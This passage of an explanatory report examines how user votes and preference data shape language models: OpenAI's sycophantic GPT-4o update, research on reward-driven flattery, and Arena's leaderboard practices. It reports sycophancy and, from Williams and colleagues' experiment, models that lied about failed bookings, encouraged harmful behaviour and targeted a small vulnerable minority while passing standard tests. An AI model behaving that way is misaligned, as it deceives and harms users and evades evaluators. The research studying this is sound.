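OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

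OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the baker asks ChatGPT about opening a second shop, and her sums don't add up. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

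The flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 29%, even though the candid answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged.

It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, describes such votes as something the company already used to teach its models. The later account mentions an "additional" signal without explaining how it differed from earlier ones.

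OpenAI established what it had changed and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was less certain about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI wrote that these changes "may have played a part" in combination. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports removing the changes one at a time to separate their effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

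The system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, also contributed to the flattery. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying the company launched the update with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". In that prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI says that changing the prompt removed much of the harm, but the company still replaced the model, so the prompt was probably not the whole cause.

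### Why agreement wins votes

A vote records how the user felt about an answer at the time. If ChatGPT tells the baker that her second shop is a brilliant idea, she may click thumbs-up that afternoon. If the shop loses money six months later, she is unlikely to find the old conversation and change her vote. OpenAI made much the same point when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

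Training can magnify even a slight preference for flattery among users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a model agree with more false beliefs if the starting model's answers that agree with such beliefs tend to get higher rewards than its answers that correct them.

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that originally agreed with 20% of false claims would then agree with about 27% of them when β is 0.5, and about 65% when β is 0.1. The bias increases agreement most where the model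 is already unsure whether to agree, since a model that originally agreed with only one false claim in 1,000 would still agree with fewer than 1% of them even when β is 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. But someone must first identify the false beliefs, which is much easier in arithmetic than in a plan to open a shop.

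### What OpenAI knew before the release

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting whether a model harms well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

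The A/B test also favored the new version, known inside OpenAI as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery had raised the reward by pleasing users, it would probably have raised these measures too. Unlike Meta's A/B test, which had exposed V12's overfitting, OpenAI's test did not reveal a problem.

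Some of OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

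OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users started complaining almost immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The restored version, known as GG, had come out in late March and was also sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

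The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how much the flattery contributed, but they show that more was at stake than a few embarrassing compliments. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

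### What application builders received

Developers could use GPT-4o through the API by choosing either a standard API version or the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI wrote in its developer documentation that the alias pointed to the version then in ChatGPT, and recommended the standard API versions for most products.

Reports differ on whether the April update reached the alias. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on release day that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) said that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI may have updated the alias a little later, or withdrawn HH before doing so. OpenAI's two accounts discuss only ChatGPT. Companies on standard API versions therefore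 almost certainly avoided HH, while those on the alias may have had it for a few days. Alias users probably used GG for much longer, since it was ChatGPT's model both before and after HH.

Suppose the website company had used the alias for an assistant that comments on bakers' drafts. The assistant might suddenly have started calling every headline wonderful, although the company had changed nothing. The company's own ratings might even have gone up. A better check would have been to keep a fixed set of deliberately bad drafts and count how many each new version praised.

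A month before the update, Willison (2025) warned that the alias was risky to build on because it changed without notice. In October 2026, OpenAI still offered a moving alias, now called chat-latest, but recommended its GPT-6 models for production use. Developers who avoid such aliases can still see a model's tone change. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and said users should notice more measured and grounded answers.

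### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process. Their training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad rating for each answer, not a comparison between two answers.

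They tried four situations:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour and rewarded the model for giving it.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this.
- Some users asked for advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time.
- Others asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, agree with extreme opinions and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Users could not check its claims about bookings, so they gave it good ratings when it lied and bad ones when it admitted the error.

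In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users give sensible feedback and only a small minority reward harmful approval. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and behaved badly only with them. To see why so few users are enough, suppose harmful approval gets a reward of +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone would produce an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Giving it only to the susceptible users produces an average of 0.02, which is better than never giving it. The behaviour continues to increase the average reward as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

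The safeguards often failed. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings and stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. Models trained with the extra safety data scored better on these tests but remained harmful in the therapy setting.

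These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers deliberately created feedback that a model could exploit. They call their set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. Even so, they anticipated the risk of training on users' approval. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice, and users complained within hours. But if the model had flattered only 2% of users, the averages in an A/B test would hardly have changed.

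Users can also vote dishonestly, and Williams and colleagues warn that such votes can influence a model trained on them.

### Does user feedback still produce flattery?

Recent research suggests that human preferences are one of several sources of sycophancy. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with the user is often right, as when a baker says that sourdough needs time to rise. They therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it.

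In Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap between the first two figures was 8.6 percentage points. It was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic, whose paid workers judged answers as if they had asked the questions themselves, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

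The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, much as ChatGPT's users do, so their votes may better predict which answers would get a thumbs-up.

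Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple claim that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. But even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Arena comparisons, more than the 55% in the amplification example above. Some of those answers won by agreeing with valid claims, so 59% overstates the preference for flattery.

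*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The earlier stage, in which models imitate example answers, used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training and included the most sycophantic datasets.

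This is good evidence that removing preference data wouldn't remove sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because the three models learned from prepared datasets instead of ongoing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Larger models wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models may have passed on sycophancy from their own preference training.

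Part of the disagreement comes from counting different behaviours as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish deferring to a claim in the question from abandoning an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models. The base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, all deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user said only, "I don't think that's right." Every version with later training abandoned its answers more often than its base model did.

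Yang and colleagues found that base models often changed their answers when challenged, but the objections in the study became progressively more forceful and included justifications and citations. A model that changes its answer after seeing a citation may be responding to apparent evidence, which a bare objection doesn't provide.

Sycophancy can also increase without training on user votes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the question included the user's own belief. An application builder that asks for a friendlier tone may therefore also get a less accurate model. Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose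 criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with the model's behaviour or personality even if the A/B results looked good, and it planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, three years before the rollback.

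SycoDrift, a test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is an example of a more careful check. It has 3,298 messages written for 953 invented users, with labels for the validity of each claim, the stakes and whether the user seems open to disagreement. The grader flags answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. It agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time.

The researchers tested 14 models with and without information about the user. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when it came from a different user, while long analytical text slightly reduced it. A provider that tests only blank conversations will therefore underestimate sycophancy in products that remember their users. Likewise, if the website company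 gives its assistant a profile of each baker, it needs to test the assistant with those profiles. It also needs to check the results separately for different kinds of user, because an average could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

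## Arena: public votes as preference data for model makers

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models without knowing which is which and vote for the one they prefer. It ranks the models by these votes and shares some of the votes and conversations with the companies that make the models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and later shortened its name to Arena.

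Volunteers vote on Arena, and each model provider decides what to learn from their votes. Those decisions affect everyone who uses the provider's models, most of whom have never voted on Arena. Application builders are reluctant to share data with providers, so Arena gives providers another source of feedback, in which volunteers judge responses to requests they wrote themselves.

### Blind votes and Arena scores

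In a "battle", a visitor types a request and gets answers from two models picked by Arena. She can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the reveal don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Nobody pays the voters, but they can use many models for free, including some not yet released.

Arena discards votes on over-represented prompts (around 10% of votes), votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats with a single model, a tenth of which it turns into battles. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.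 Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale borrowed from chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that on this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score_A − score_B)/400))

A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points only 51.4%, so a model can rank several places above another that voters like almost as much. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

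A single score per model is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that in Arena's votes, the effect of a given score difference depends partly on how similar the two models' answers are.

### Comparing web pages and apps

In December 2024, Arena opened a version for web development. A visitor describes an app, two models each build it, and the visitor tries both versions before voting. Code Arena is its successor, and Google uses a similar format for Build Arena in its own developer tool. Code Arena's voters cast a single vote that covers whether the app works, how usable it is, whether it matches the request, and what Arena calls "design, taste, and aesthetics".

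Model rankings also vary by the kind of page. Arena analysed more than 250,000 prompts and sorted web development into seven categories, including games, dashboards and marketing websites. Marketing websites, which would include a bakery's site, make up a growing share of requests. In Arena's comparison from May 2026, GPT-5.5 was particularly strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out in marketing websites and consumer apps. For a company that builds sites for bakers, the category ranking is therefore a more useful starting point than the overall one.

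Votes on web pages can also train a model. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), several of them from Arena, trained a reward model on 20,160 private pairs of websites from Code Arena. A reward model that reads only code can miss faults that are obvious to anyone who opens the page. The researchers therefore had an AI agent perform 30 actions on each site, such as clicking and typing, and gave the reward model a recording as well as the code. On 6,858 newer pairs, their model picked the voter's favourite 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a reward model that saw only code.

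They then trained the coding model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained only on the recordings. This improved the coding model's win rate over its starting version by 6.7 percentage points. Training with a code-only reward model produced sites of about the same quality, but with the recordings-only one, the share of sites that failed to build was 7.2 percentage points lower and the code was 35.7% shorter. The code-only reward had apparently led the model to write more code than it needed.

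These are useful gains from a fairly small number of votes. But most of the votes aren't available to other developers. Arena published 6,390 of the newer pairs, less than a third of the number in its private training set.

### What model makers receive

A provider can test several versions of an unreleased model on Arena at once, each under its own codename. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each version stays in the battles until its score stabilizes, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the provider withdraws it. Arena then gives the provider the result privately. It also shares conversation data from the tests to help the provider improve its models. The public sees a score only if the provider releases the model.

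The provider thus finds out which of its versions people prefer and gets examples to learn from. It can also see requests that Arena doesn't share with it, because many models run on their makers' own servers. Arena's *Privacy Policy* warns that outside AI providers may access personal information users share. But the requests that reach a provider's server don't include votes, which visitors cast later on Arena's site.

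Providers can also pay for Arena's "AI Evaluations" service, which, according to LMArena's 2025 announcement, offers detailed analyses, guaranteed delivery times and "representative samples of feedback data". Its customers include AI laboratories and companies that build on their models. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, with laboratories paying according to the number of battles, votes and prompts. When Arena extended Code Arena to cover full apps with databases, it told laboratories that they would gain "critical data required to train the next generation of intelligent systems".

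Most of Arena's customers are companies that it ranks or that use the models it ranks. Arena promises to evaluate every model by the same method, whether or not its maker pays. This promise covers scoring but doesn't guarantee a small developer as much data as a large customer gets.

The rules have changed considerably in a year. The table compares the policy LMArena (2025) published on May 27, 2025, with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30.

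| | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a public score | 3,000, or fewer if the score was already precise enough | At least 1,000 |
| Scores that include votes from private tests | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than 10 models were in private tests in parallel | "Preliminary" until there are "enough" fresh votes |
| Data for providers | Samples of up to 20% of votes from private tests; on request, early access to data with their models' answers | Conversation data from private tests, with no stated limit |
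| Data for the public | All votes behind the leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data |
| Match between tested and released model | No written confirmation mentioned | Written confirmation if the score appears before the model's full release |
| How often models appear | Published weights that favoured new and leading models | Usually equal, with adjustments; at least 20% of battles involve only public models |

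Arena's policy has become stricter about what a provider must release, but vaguer about data. In the original policy of March 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, promised that any data it shared early with providers would be a subset of what it later published (LMSYS, 2024). By May 2025, the policy no longer included that promise. The newest version keeps the vague wording on data and adds a requirement that models be available worldwide.

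Arena now tells voters more about where their judgements go. An earlier version of LMArena's *FAQ* said conversations might be shared and posted publicly. The current version also mentions "private evaluations with model providers", and Arena's *How It Works* says model developers receive some of visitors' feedback.

### Llama 4: one model for voters, another for customers

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable one. Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report in The Verge quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

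LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the standard version, which was in 32nd place by April 12. The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the differences between scores were often marginal, so the fall in rank probably makes the difference in votes look larger than it was.

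Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. That denial doesn't really address the complaint about Arena, which has no stored answers to memorise and where a provider can do well by training a model to write the way voters like.

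Application builders bore the risk, because a website company that chose Maverick for its score would have built its product on a different version from the one Arena's voters had rated. It is unclear what data Meta used to tune the experimental version, so the episode doesn't show that Meta tuned it on Arena's votes. But it helps explain why Arena now asks model makers to confirm in writing that a model with an early score is the one they will release.

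### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had also been testing other versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 in the period before Llama 4's release and argued that a few large companies had much better access to Arena than everyone else. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that never reached the leaderboard, it also uses 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025. Google had 10 private versions in that period, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had 16 additional private versions on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

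A provider can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose it submits ten identical copies, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

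More versions also bring in more data. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share from the number of battles its models took part in.

| Group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

Private tests were only one reason for the gap. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, without listing most of them as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

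To test the data's value, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example answers. The copies had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of their examples came from Arena battles. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
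|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to Arena.

Repeated prompts probably explain some of the gain. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. But the MMLU result is weak evidence of overfitting, because a model could become much more helpful and pleasant to talk to without learning any more law or chemistry. A better test would compare the three copies on requests from people who don't use Arena, such as the website company's customers.

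### Arena's reply and what remains disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the main findings. It objected, for example, that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ largely because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's. LMArena didn't dispute the shares for Google and OpenAI in its reply. It said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that large laboratories often make these models.

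LMArena also denied having a secret policy that favoured large companies. It said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. But it also promised to state in future that providers could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules weren't clear. Large companies can also make more use of the same permission, since a university laboratory rarely has 27 versions of a model to test.

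The two sides hardly disagree about the facts of the identical copies. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference between the scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result.

The size of this advantage is still disputed. Singh and colleagues put the boost at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, the boost was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank to nothing as new votes arrived.

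If the versions are identical, new votes will show that the top score was luck. If their true popularity varies by a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will be about 31 points more popular than the average one and will keep that lead as new votes come in. More Arena votes can't settle whether this is a benefit. LMArena considers it one because its votes have helped a provider find its best model, but Singh and colleagues would object that the provider has only found the version that Arena's visitors like best.

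LMArena's last major objection was that the 112% gain doesn't show how scores from human voters would change, because it was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps models with the kinds of requests Arena users make, but it doesn't show how many points a provider would gain on the leaderboard.

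Arena has since adopted some of the changes the researchers wanted. It publishes a list of retired models and marks scores that depend on votes from before a model's release. It hasn't adopted their two main proposals, to publish the results of every private test and to set a fixed limit on versions, such as three at a time. Providers can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its score private.

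### Style control

A model can also gain votes through its style, because Arena's voters tend to prefer agreeable answers and long ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a model's score and removes that part.

The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

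Here z measures how much longer answer A is than answer B, and γ is the effect of length on votes. LMSYS fits γ and all the models' scores together, using every battle. It bases z on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts for more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02). LMSYS then rescales these values so that it can compare length with the other features, which are the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text.

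Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit of z longer would win about 56% of the time. If a model beats another in 60% of battles and its answers are always one unit longer, style control reduces its expected win rate to about 54%.

The effect on the rankings of August 2024 was considerable. Some models shared a rank because their scores were too close to separate.

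| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

At least three explanations fit the same γ, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the true one with the bias removed. Voters may be impressed by long answers that are no better. They may like long answers because these more often contain a useful explanation. Or they may find the formatting itself useful, as when a list of opening hours is easier to read than a paragraph. Only the first is clearly a bias. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and couldn't rule out such hidden causes, and it planned randomised trials.

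A trial could show voters the same content with and without headings to test whether headings win votes. Judging whether they should win votes would also require measuring what readers gained, for instance by checking how quickly a baker's customers found out when the shop opened. The answer probably also varies by task. Arena found that style had a different effect when answers came from search tools, and in August 2025 it made scores without style control the default on its search leaderboard while it studied the matter.

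Style control also changes only the leaderboard, so a provider that trains on the raw votes will still teach its model to write long answers unless it corrects for this itself.

### Who votes, and how their standards change

Whether Arena's preferences suit a product depends on who voted, and outsiders know little about the voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data comes from people who chose both to use Arena and to vote. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the language of the prompt is the only clue to a voter's background in the release of votes from April to July 2025. The released data also doesn't identify voters, so one enthusiast may account for many votes.

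The prompts give some indication of who votes. Singh and colleagues think Arena's users lean towards software developers. In an early set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the users have become more international. But a provider can't pick out the votes of small shopkeepers or give them more weight.

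Voters also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of unchanged models, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their requests or the site. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% across all the votes studied. In the 14 pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

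The change persisted when the researchers accounted for prompt difficulty and language. It also appeared in repeated votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individuals raised their standards as better models became familiar. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so people had not changed their minds about which of two old models was better.

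This is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of single ratings. A thumbs-up from 2023 reflects a different standard than one from 2024, but a reward model trained on both would treat them as equal. For providers that do use single ratings, Chen and colleagues suggest correcting them with the ratings that unchanged models received in the same period.

In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, a service that uses a reward model trained on millions of votes in place of human voters. It ranks a new model in under an hour. For models released after its training data ended in April, its rankings correlated at more than 0.98 with those from live votes. Arena still describes human preferences as "a moving target" and updates the scores once enough people have voted. It suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models. A provider that used it to choose among hundreds of its own versions would risk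 the problem Meta had with V12, which did better with a reward model than with users.

### Do votes predict satisfaction with a product?

There is little direct evidence on this. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, point out that Arena compares single answers or short conversations, while a product also has a price, an interface and rules about what it refuses. They surveyed AI users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums, and received 388 responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, average satisfaction was practically the same for Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78), and lower for Gemini (3.51).

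ChatGPT's users rated its interface as their most important reason for choosing it, which a blind vote can't measure. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who came to ChatGPT after another assistant gave it 2.82. The sample is small and far from typical, and the researchers didn't compare satisfaction with Arena scores. Still, the results suggest that a modest lead on the leaderboard could easily be outweighed by other things that affect how people feel about a product.

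Arena has begun to use signals other than votes. In June 2026, it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that draws on what users do during a task, such as downloading a file, trying again or expressing disapproval. These signals have also needed correcting. One measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit, while one that made many had more chances to pass. In September, Arena changed the calculation to count every turn it could judge, including those the model got right the first time.

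## Apple's designer study: comments, sketches and edits instead of votes

A vote between two web pages records which one somebody preferred, but not what was wrong with either. Designers usually give more detail by writing notes, marking up a screenshot, or opening the file and fixing the problem. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback in these forms trains a model better than votes do.

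The researchers recruited 21 professional designers at Apple, where most of the team worked. The designers had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. The researchers used the designers' judgements of the pages to train open-weight models from the Qwen family. This was a research project, so the results did not affect end users.

The designers reported spending 33% of their working time revising, 26% commenting and 26% sketching. They spent only 9% on tasks that resembled ranking.

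### Four ways to judge a page

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a coding model, wrote 32 versions of a page for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, an automatic quality model, scored them, and the researchers kept the 8 highest-scoring versions for each description so that designers wouldn't have to review obviously broken pages.

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four interfaces, in random order:

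- **Ranking:** The designer sees two pages for the same description and picks the better one. If both are poor, she picks the better starting point for fixing.
- **Commenting:** She types a list of criticisms of a single page.
- **Sketching:** She draws boxes or points on a screenshot and writes a note for each.
- **Revising:** She opens the page in a design program, changes it and uploads the new version.

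A ranking is already a preference pair. For the other three kinds of feedback, the researchers used the original page as the rejected version and an improved page as the chosen one. When a designer revised a page, her revision was the improved version. When she only commented, the researchers gave her comments and the page's code to Qwen2.5-Coder and asked it to make the changes. They did the same with sketches, but attached each note to the code for the element that overlapped most with the designer's box.

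Suppose a designer wants the opening hours on a bakery's page to be larger. If she draws a box around them and writes "make this text larger", the model receives the code for that text along with her note. With only a typed comment, she has to describe which text she means, and the model has to find it. Comments averaged 87 characters, about twice the length of sketch notes.

The pipeline labelled every rewritten page as "chosen", whether or not it was better than the original. A pair made from a comment therefore depends on the model's editing skill as well as the designer's judgement. Wu and colleagues give "improve the information hierarchy of this screen" as an example of a comment that a model may fail to carry out.

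### Training the reward model and the generator

The reward model scores a screenshot against a written description. Wu and colleagues started from a version of UIClip that had not learned from human preferences, and retrained only its last layer. UIClip turns images and texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measures how well they match. The researchers combined three texts into one target:

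target = v_good − 0.45 × v_poor − 0.05 × v_empty

Here v_good represents a well-designed page that fits the description, v_poor a badly designed one, and v_empty an empty screen. A page scores well if it resembles the first and differs from the other two.

Training then adjusted the scores to fit the designers' pairs, using this loss:

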